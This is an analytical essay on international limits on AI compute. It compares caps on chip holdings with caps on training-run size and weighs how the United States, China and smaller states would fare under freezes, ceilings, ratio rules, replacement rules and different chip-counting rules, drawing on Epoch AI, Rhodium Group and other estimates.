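# How chip-rich and chip-poor states would rank limits on AI chip holdings against limits on training runs

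## The two kinds of cap and who holds the chips

Building and running advanced AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Few companies make them, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and they sit in large, power-hungry buildings. This makes them one of the few parts of AI development that governments could hope to count, and so an obvious target for an international agreement. An agreement could limit how many chips a state or company holds, or it could leave holdings alone and limit how much computation goes into training any one model. The United States has most of the world's AI hardware, and the two limits would affect that lead differently, so governments have reason to disagree about which to sign. Few have taken a public position on either, so most claims about their preferences have to be inferred from their interests.

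American diplomats might offer two draft treaties to a state with a tenth of the computing power of the United States. Under the first, both countries would stop adding hardware on a fixed date. Under the second, both could buy as much hardware as they like, but neither could train a model above a certain size. The first draft would hold the state at a tenth of American computing power for as long as the treaty lasts, though it would also halt an American build-up that might otherwise have left the state at a twentieth. Under the second, the state could build a model as large as the largest American one, but the Americans would keep ten times as much hardware to run their models. Which draft the state should prefer depends on two questions that have no agreed answer: whether it would have caught up without a treaty, and whether the advantage in AI comes from having the biggest model or from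 running many copies of a good one.

### What each cap would limit

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Huawei's Ascend line, the leading Chinese example. Each chip combines silicon that does the arithmetic with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that supply it with data. China is short of HBM.

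Compute, the computing power available for AI, is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express any AI chip's computing power as a number of H100s. This allows a better comparison between countries than counting chips, since a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them amount to about 2.3 million H100e.

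The H100e unit counts a chip's rated arithmetic speed but ignores memory, the connections between chips and software. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A party could therefore stay under a treaty ceiling set in H100e and still gain capacity by replacing its old chips with better-balanced new ones.

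A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. An H100 chip peaks at roughly two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak for 100 days would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference means running a model after it has been trained, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can usually do both jobs, so a limit on chip holdings restricts inference as well as training, while a limit on training runs restricts only training.

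A run cap limits the FLOP used in any single training run, whoever performs it. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, the run in the last paragraph would be legal, but one twice as large would not. The cap would not limit inference or the number of runs within it.

A holdings cap limits the total compute that a state or firm may hold, and it comes in several forms. Suppose the United States has 15 million H100e and the negotiator's country has 1.5 million. A freeze caps each party at what it holds on a given date, here 15 million and 1.5 million. An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for every party. If that maximum were 5 million H100e, the United States would have to give up two-thirds of its chips, while the other country could more than triple its stock. A ratio cap fixes the proportion between the parties' totals, say at five to one, but lets the totals change. Much of the bargaining would be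 about existing stocks, the chips that parties hold when the agreement starts, because a freeze lets every party keep them while a low equal ceiling makes the largest holders give some up.

A cluster cap falls between a run cap and a holdings cap. It limits the compute joined together in one installation but not the national total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A cluster cap set between those two sizes would force changes at Colossus 2 but not at Horinger. SpaceX could comply without giving up any chips by spreading them over enough sites.

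The compute gap is the ratio of one state's compute to another's, which is ten to one in the negotiator's case. A chip-rich state has a large share of the world's compute on its territory or held by its firms, and a chip-poor state has a small share. The United States is chip-rich. China is chip-poor compared with the United States but chip-rich compared with everyone else, so its interests are harder to infer from its position.

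### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. These shares, released in October 2026, rest mainly on customs records, which work unusually well for this purpose because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report gives the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%, so the lead was still widening then.

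Ownership is even more concentrated, in the hands of a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total was about 20 million at the time. 何 cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of frontier capacity at the end of 2025, which would make the American stock about 15 million H100e.

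The American share by location and the five companies' share by ownership are both just above 70%, which is partly a coincidence. The big American firms build data centres abroad, and a lot of compute inside the United States belongs to companies outside the five. A holdings cap would need a rule for whether chips in an American company's Norwegian data centre count against the American total or the Norwegian one. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, ran into the same problem when they mapped the whole AI supply chain. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain but found only one position on Swiss territory, while Vietnam's firms held one position and its territory hosted four. A government's options depend partly on whether its connection is through company headquarters or territory, and they point out that neither by itself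 establishes government control.

Governments themselves own very few AI chips. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI finds that even in these projects, companies rather than states appear to own most of the hardware. A treaty that limits what a state "holds" will therefore nearly always limit what private firms hold under that state's jurisdiction or on its soil.

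The firms that train the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using around 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a cap on firms' holdings counted only the chips they own, it would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic and would mainly restrict the cloud companies they rent from, while a cap on training runs would apply to whichever firm does the training.

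Outside the United States and China, the shares are small and less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, puts Europe at roughly 5% of world compute, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. Most of that compute is in the Nordic countries. Based on the projects that companies and governments have announced, Europe's share would reach 8% in 2028 and then fall to a little over 5% in 2031.

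Epoch AI's location figures leave 18% for everyone outside the United States and China, so if Europe has 5%, the remaining countries have around 13%. This combines two data sets that measure slightly different things, so the true figure could easily be a few points higher or lower. Europe 2031 expects these countries to have around 11% by the end of the decade, more than Europe, because of very large plans in a few places: 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. With Canada and Brazil, the announcements total almost 24 GW, compared with the roughly 21 GW that the forecast expects in the whole of Europe by 2031. Companies do not build everything they announce, and the forecast acknowledges that projects of this size may be more likely to fail there than in the United States or Europe. Still, several states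 that are chip-poor today do not expect to remain so.

### Why the figures for China differ

Published estimates of China's share run from about 5% to about 11%. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers chose to count.

The low figure measures ownership. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's reported revenue in China and from sales of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for that market, then added AMD's and Huawei's chips. This method leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Nvidia's accounts record as sales to other buyers, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

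The figure of about 10% counts the compute that physically ended up in China from 2022 onwards. One plausible reason it is higher is that customs records can catch hardware that company accounts attribute to another country. The two counts also cover different periods.

China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 reports that it is around 5% in H100e and 11.5% in gigawatts of power, using the same data on owners. The share is larger in power because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. It is larger still in a count of chips, about 18% in 何's report, because so many of the chips in China are weak. None of these figures is wrong, but Chinese negotiators would notice that a treaty capping megawatts would treat China as a bigger holder than one capping H100e.

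All of this assumes that outsiders can tell how many chips each state holds. The Federal Reserve (2026) counts only verified Chinese systems in its comparison and warns that the result is a lower bound, because coverage is limited and data on Chinese computing are generally opaque. Any freeze on chip holdings would have to begin with states declaring their stocks, and foreign governments would have trouble checking China's declaration.

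Rented compute is hard to assign to a country under a holdings cap. Chinese AI companies have leased Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally permitted until late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Chinese laboratories use these chips, but the chips are in Malaysia and a non-Chinese company may own them. A holdings cap would count them against Malaysia or the owner's home country, and not against China unless the treaty counted use. A run cap would cover them without a special clause, because it applies to the training run wherever the chips are. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this leasing, so it may soon decline.

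### How much compute smugglers have brought in

The illegal part of China's stock is large enough to change the compute gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's.

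Epoch AI estimated the same quantity twice, from opposite ends. One estimate starts with diversion, meaning chips that leave the legal supply chain outside China. The researchers listed every case they could find in indictments and press investigations. The two largest cases involve Supermicro, a server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The full list comes to a little under 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI then adjusted that number down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Its median estimate was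 about 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is not a crime and journalists can talk to the sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a plausible annual volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, which gave a median of about 700,000. It then combined the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, to get the published range.

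The weakest part of the estimate is the detection rate. Epoch AI based its figure of a quarter partly on what is known about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of 10% to 80%, so the rate is close to unknown. The two halves of the estimate also share some evidence, since a few of the same smugglers appear in both.

Agreement with other estimates adds less support than it seems to, because the estimates are not fully independent. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security put the flow in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk's figure builds on the Center's, and Epoch AI borrowed the Center's method for its dealer estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which may well be Epoch AI's, since Epoch AI counted 466,000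 chips before converting to H100e.

Trade statistics give a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy around 170,000 H100e, and that is through Malaysia alone. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, presents data showing that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be around a twentieth of world capacity at the start of 2026, which Europe 2031 puts at about 30 GW. Both findings make the bottom of Epoch AI's range look less likely than the middle.

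Epoch AI says that 300,000 H100e is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which puts the legal stock near 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives China between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a median of about 1.9 million. The American stock of around 15 million is therefore roughly ten times China's if smuggling was at the bottom of the range, eight times at the median, and a little over five times at the top. The negotiator with a tenth of American compute is close to a Chinese one. Declaring its chips would also be difficult for her government, because a truthful declaration would reveal the smuggled ones, and a declaration without them would commit the country to a lower starting point than the real one.

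### How the gap may move

A cap signed in 2026 would apply to a fast-growing stock of chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock grew faster over a longer period, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100 chips in 2026 alone, more than the entire world stock at the end of 2025. Moving the date of a freeze by a few months would therefore matter more than most of the other terms.

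Who gets the new chips depends largely on what the United States allows China to buy or rent and on what China can make. China's manufacturing outlook is poor for the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Because Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, a chip from 2022.

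High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's chip output. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei has been relying on that stockpile and on smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, when Nvidia's output may be approaching 100 million. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese makers could supply to it that year, which is implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

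Projections after 2028 are less certain. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and in an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but at least twelve times Huawei's projected output for that year. If China does catch up in manufacturing, most of the gain would come at the very end of the decade or later.

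Comparing Huawei with Nvidia only roughly compares China with the United States. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete for the same memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of the output of CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Counting the chips made with the remaining third would raise China's 2028 output from 1% of Nvidia's to perhaps 1.5%. Nvidia sells worldwide, and other American companies also design chips. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's projected output for the whole year.

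*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes scenarios for American policy, each with two versions that depend on how well China expands its own chip production. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies use American compute remotely through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

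| US policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Fails to scale up | 7x | 5x |
| Transactional | Scales up | 7x | 3x |
| Strict controls | Weak growth | 12x | 17x |
| Strict controls | Optimistic growth | 12x | 5x |

Strict enforcement thus doubles the gap in 2027, from 6x to 12x. After that, the gap depends mostly on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely course is a muddle between the two policies, with Washington wary of Chinese retaliation and its advisers gaining and losing influence. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei up to 2028 fit the weak version better than the optimistic one, but they offer little evidence about 2030, when Rhodium Group's two versions of strict policy differ most.

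The gaps under a holdings cap could differ from those in that table. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Under the transactional policy, part of the narrowing to 3x or 5x would come from Chinese companies renting chips owned by American companies. A treaty that counted chips by owner would count those as American, so the measured gap would be wider. Washington could also cut off Chinese companies' access to the rented chips at any time.

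## What each cap would do to the gap between states

To compare the caps, suppose the world's compute is 100 units, of which the United States has 72, China 10 and everyone else 18. These numbers are Epoch AI's figures for each share of the compute added since 2022. They also work for total compute, because the stock has grown so fast that older chips are a small part of it.

In the second half of 2026, one unit is about 400,000 H100e, based on a world total of roughly 40 million, which is close to two estimates. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres had about 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. This implies a total of 44 million, but that figure is rough because the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction. If the 20 million H100e of late 2025 grew at Emberson's rate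 of 3.3-fold a year, the total would have been about 36 million by mid-2026.

### Limits on holdings

Under a freeze, the United States keeps 7.2 times as much compute as China and a lead of 62 units.

If every state cut its holdings by half, the United States would have 36 units and China 5. The ratio would be the same, but the American lead would shrink from 62 units to 31. China's view of the cut should depend on how it expects that lead to hurt it. Some contests depend on the ratio, as when one side's AI agents look for holes in software and the other side's agents try to patch them first, and halving both sides' chips changes little in those contests. But if China mainly fears what the Americans could do with their surplus chips, it gains from halving the surplus. Either way, it would have to meet its own needs with 5 units instead of 10.

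A cut to 36 units would force a choice in the United States between the leading AI developers and everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division were using at the end of 2025, and its median estimates total about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were running worldwide at that time, so the five were using roughly 40% to 50% of the total. An American stock of 36 units would fall slightly short of the five developers' needs and leave nothing for ranking adverts, recommending videos or serving smaller AI companies.

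An equal ceiling of 20 units would make the United States give up 52 units, nearly three-quarters of its stock, while China could double its own. The American cut could happen within months. China would need another 4 million H100e to reach the ceiling, about four and a half times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The ratio of American to Chinese holdings would therefore drop quickly to two to one and might stay near there for years, unless China could buy the surplus American chips. China would care a great deal whether the treaty made the owners of that surplus, about 21 million H100e, destroy, store or sell it.

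An equal ceiling for each state does not limit the world total. Only the United States has more than 20 units, and if ten states eventually reached that ceiling, the world would have 200 units, twice as many as before the treaty.

A ratio cap of two to one does not fix either side's total. China could grow to 36 if the United States stayed at 72, but the United States would have to come down to 20 if China stayed at 10. A treaty that fixed only the ratio would therefore let China hold down the American total by declining to build. It would also let the United States raise its own limit by selling chips to China, which would give it a reason to promote the sales that its export controls now restrict. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree on at least one of the totals as well as the ratio.

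Growth allowances raise a similar choice. If both countries may grow by the same percentage and both double, the United States goes from 72 units to 144 and China from 10 to 20. The ratio stays the same, but the American lead doubles to 124 units. If each may instead add 20 units, they reach 92 and 30. The lead stays at 62 units, but the ratio falls to about three to one, and further rounds would bring it closer to one to one. Either rule could be called "equal growth", so negotiators could agree to that phrase while having different rules in mind.

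| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 72 | 10 | 7.2 | 62 |
| 50% cut for all | 36 | 5 | 7.2 | 31 |
| Equal ceiling of 20, at first | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Equal ceiling of 20, once China reaches it | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-to-1 ratio, China builds up | 72 | 36 | 2 | 36 |
| 2-to-1 ratio, United States cuts | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Equal percentage growth (both double) | 144 | 20 | 7.2 | 124 |
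| Equal absolute growth (both add 20) | 92 | 30 | 3.1 | 62 |

### Limits on training runs

A run cap leaves all of these totals alone. It sets the size of the largest run, and a state's holdings then determine how many runs of that size it can do:

capped runs per year = holdings × usable FLOP/s per chip × seconds per year ÷ cap

Usable FLOP/s means the operations a chip actually performs each second during training, which is well below its peak. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and half its peak in 8-bit. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ usable FLOP/s. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency could do twice as many runs, but the comparison between countries would not change.

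At that speed, 100,000 H100e would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. With 40 million H100e in the world, the United States could do about 3,600 such runs a year and China about 500. At the end of 2025, when about 15 million H100e were running, they could have done about 1,360 and 190. A run cap signed then would have let both countries nearly triple their number of runs within a year.

The cap on training runs equalises the largest run but leaves a seven-to-one gap in compute for everything else, which is most of what AI companies do with their chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An American company under the cap could test seven designs for every one its Chinese rival tested, then use its one full-sized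 run on the best. The formula also leaves out inference, where the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model.

The treaty would also need a rule for models that developers train in stages. If a company could take a finished model, train it for another 10²⁶ FLOP and call that a new run, the cap would restrict very little, and would restrict the country with 3,600 runs a year least. Counting the FLOP from every stage toward the cap would close this loophole, but inspectors would then need records of where each model came from.

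### The level decides whom a run cap binds

A cap doesn't directly affect a state that couldn't reach it. Suppose each state uses a tenth of its chips for one 90-day training run.

| World compute | Largest US run (FLOP) | Largest Chinese run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e (end of 2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 40 million H100e (second half of 2026) | 9.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

At the end of 2025, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs would have bound only the United States, while a cap of 10²⁶ would have bound China as well. By the second half of 2026, the higher cap binds both, though it only just binds China. It would now take a cap of around 3 × 10²⁷ to bind only the United States. If China's chip stock grows at the world rate, a cap set at twice its largest run will begin to bind it in about seven months. A run cap that seems to bind only one side when the parties sign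 it may therefore soon bind both.

Concentrating a tenth of a country's chips on one run may be harder for China than for the United States. SpaceX was aiming to expand its Colossus 2 data centre to around 1.4 million H100e in 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger, at 7% of that size, would have about 100,000. A 90-day run could use about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at Colossus 2 and about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Horinger. On that comparison, the gap in the largest run is fourteen to one, twice the gap in total compute, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP still restricts only the Americans. Companies may get round the limits of a single site by training one model across several, and Barnett warns that progress in such distributed training could seriously weaken attempts to cap training runs.

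Smaller states would gain the most from a low cap on training runs. A country with one unit could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using a tenth of its chips, and without a cap the largest American run would be 72 times as big. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would reduce that to eight times as big, and a cap of 10²⁶ would remove the difference. To finish a run at the cap in 90 days, a country would need about 320,000 H100e for 10²⁷ FLOP, 32,000 for 10²⁶ and about 320 for 10²⁴.

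The last figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their limit is less compute than was used to train some models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nearly every country with a data centre could train a model at the limit, so these states would no longer differ in the size of the largest new model they could train. The United States could still do about 360,000 runs of that size a year, and China 50,000. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the disadvantages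 of their agreement.

Holdings caps only loosely limit the largest training run. Under a freeze, the United States could train a model with ten times as much compute by using all 72 of its units for one 90-day run instead of a tenth of them. Even an equal ceiling of 20 units would allow a run of 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly three times what a tenth of the present American stock could do. A government that mainly fears a single very powerful model would need a much lower ceiling, or a run cap as well as the holdings cap.

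### Why a freeze depends on forecasts

Governments would compare a freeze with what they expect to happen without one. Suppose American compute would triple every year and Chinese compute would double. After two years, the United States would have 648 units and China 40, or 16 to one. A Chinese government that expected this would be better off in relative terms with a freeze at seven to one, though it would have 30 fewer units. If the growth rates were reversed, the countries would reach 288 and 90 units, or about three to one. A freeze would then hurt China's relative position, since the ratio would otherwise fall by more than half.

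A freeze therefore helps a state that expects to lose ground and hurts one that expects to gain it. If both would otherwise grow by the same percentage, a freeze doesn't change their relative position. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, with today's ratio in between, so the Chinese government could reasonably be unsure whether it would gain or lose ground without a freeze. If relative position were all that mattered, both countries would want a freeze only if each feared that the other was about to pull ahead, and neither would sign if each was confident of gaining.

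The length of the freeze matters for the same reason. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A country in that position would gain from a freeze that ended in 2028, but might lose from one that continued into the 2030s if it hoped to catch up in manufacturing later. It might therefore insist on an expiry date, which the leading country would have reason to resist.

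Compute acquired before the freeze would also affect the gap. The world's stock of compute grows by about 10% a month, so six months of negotiation would raise the total from 100 units to about 182. If the United States got 78% of the new compute, as 何 reports it did in the first half of 2026, and China got a tenth, they would enter the freeze with about 136 and 18 units. The ratio would hardly change, but the American lead would grow from 62 units to about 118. Announcing a date would also encourage everyone to buy early, and the country with better access to new chips could buy more. Backdating the freeze to before the talks began would remove that incentive, but parties would have to give up chips they had bought legally.

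A run cap requires less forecasting, because a state that later acquires more chips can keep and use them.

### Replacing worn-out chips

A freeze also needs a rule for chips that wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. Its *AI Chip Sales*, which tracks how many chips the main designers have sold, does not explicitly account for retired chips, because new sales are so large that retirements hardly affect the total. Under a freeze, the total would no longer grow, so retirements would visibly reduce it.

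If the treaty banned replacements, it would slowly become a disarmament treaty. Suppose every chip lasts four years and the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year before the freeze. Most chips would be less than a year old when the freeze began. Only about 9% would have worn out after two years and 30% after three, and the remaining 70% would wear out in the fourth year. The parties would feel little pressure at first, then lose most of their compute within months of each other. They would probably foresee this and reopen the treaty.

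If a cap on chip holdings allowed one new chip for each old one, it would permit a large build-up of compute, since a new chip can do several times the work of one from 2022. It could also change the ratio of American to Chinese compute, since China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute. If every country replaced every chip with the same new model, China's share of compute would rise to about 18%, and the United States would have at most 4.6 times as much compute as China, down from 7.2 times. But China might be unable to buy or make that model. If it had to use Huawei's chips while American companies used Nvidia's newest, one-for-one replacement would widen the gap.

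The remaining option is to let states replace retired compute with equal compute, so a state retiring 1 million H100e could install 1 million H100e of new chips. This would keep the numbers at 72 and 10 but still allow some improvement through better memory and connections. Epoch AI's figures imply that each H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for running AI agents in a single year. The countries that could buy the newest chips would get most of this benefit.

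### Whose chips count

The previous examples assume that every chip belongs to one country, but many don't. Suppose there are 6 units in Malaysia, in addition to the 72 in the United States and the 10 in China. American companies own the units in Malaysia and rent half of them to Chinese companies.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Malaysia | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 72 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 |
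| By owner | 78 | 10 | 0 | 7.8 |
| By user | 75 | 13 | 0 | 5.8 |

The rows of this table count the same chips in different ways, and the ratio ranges from under six to nearly eight. China would look weakest under the ownership count, which would help it argue for a larger allowance. Under the user count, it would have to include rented chips that the owner or the American government could take away.

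Each rule would also change where companies put their chips. If the treaty counted by territory, the United States could meet an equal ceiling of 20 by moving its surplus to friendly countries with room under their own ceilings. Its companies would still own the chips, but the host countries would gain some power over them, since they could tax, inspect or seize them. If the treaty counted by owner, companies would have a reason to put chips into foreign subsidiaries and joint ventures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria, because outside investors or data-centre developers co-own some of the hardware. Researchers can accept that imprecision, but a treaty's inspectors would need a legal definition of ownership, and companies' lawyers would look for gaps in it.

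Counting by user comes closest to measuring who benefits from the chips, but the totals would keep changing. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has around 300,000 H100e. Under a cap on the chips firms use, that contract would have moved all of those chips from SpaceX's total to Anthropic's. The choice of rule would matter as much for firms as for states. At the end of 2025, a cap of 1.5 million H100e per company would have put Google and Meta over the limit and barely affected OpenAI if chips were counted by owner. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, so it would have exceeded the cap if they were counted by user.

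The parties would also have to decide when a chip starts to count toward a cap. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take months to install. A freeze on running chips would leave out 20% to 40% of the hardware that companies had already paid for. A freeze on deliveries would include that hardware, and would favour whoever had the most uninstalled chips.

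### Whether caps would slow research

Caps could also affect the gap by slowing the research that makes training more efficient. To test this, Barnett asked how many past discoveries researchers could have made under a cap. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. All went into Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models these built on. From each innovation's original paper, he added up the FLOP used to train models in the experiments and estimated the combined speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little information for one or both figures.

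Many of the requirements were tiny. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Barnett then applied two caps. His hardware cap limits the chips that a researcher or developer may own and use, so it is a holdings cap set very low. His FLOP cap limits the total operations an actor may use in a period, for example 10²¹ a month. This is stricter than a run cap of the same size, since it would also stop someone from doing many small runs that together exceed the limit.

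Even severe caps would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, whether they limited hardware to eight H100s or FLOP to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. But the two caps would have blocked different work. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so the FLOP cap would have allowed it but the hardware cap would have blocked it.

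Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But 1,000 H100s is 1/400 of one unit in the worked example, so none of the holdings caps considered above would come close to stopping such research in China, or in a country with a hundredth of China's chips.

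The study is weaker evidence about how quickly different countries would make discoveries. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which leave out most failures, and a country with seven times the compute can run many more experiments that fail. Validating an idea at full scale can also take much more compute than the first paper used. The catalogue also excludes training after pretraining and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. Because of these omissions, the study probably underestimates how much compute research needs. Barnett also points to an error in the other direction, since researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. The results support his claim that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but they don't show that chip-poor states would keep up.

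A fixed run cap also gets looser over time as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the estimate Barnett uses, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. To address this, Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, propose legal restrictions on some AI research as well as on training.

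### What states would weigh

A state choosing among these caps would care about its position relative to its rivals, how much compute it could use in total, and how much room it would have to grow. It would want protection from dangerous AI, including AI that other countries build. It would also have to accept foreign inspection, which is a greater burden for some states than for others.

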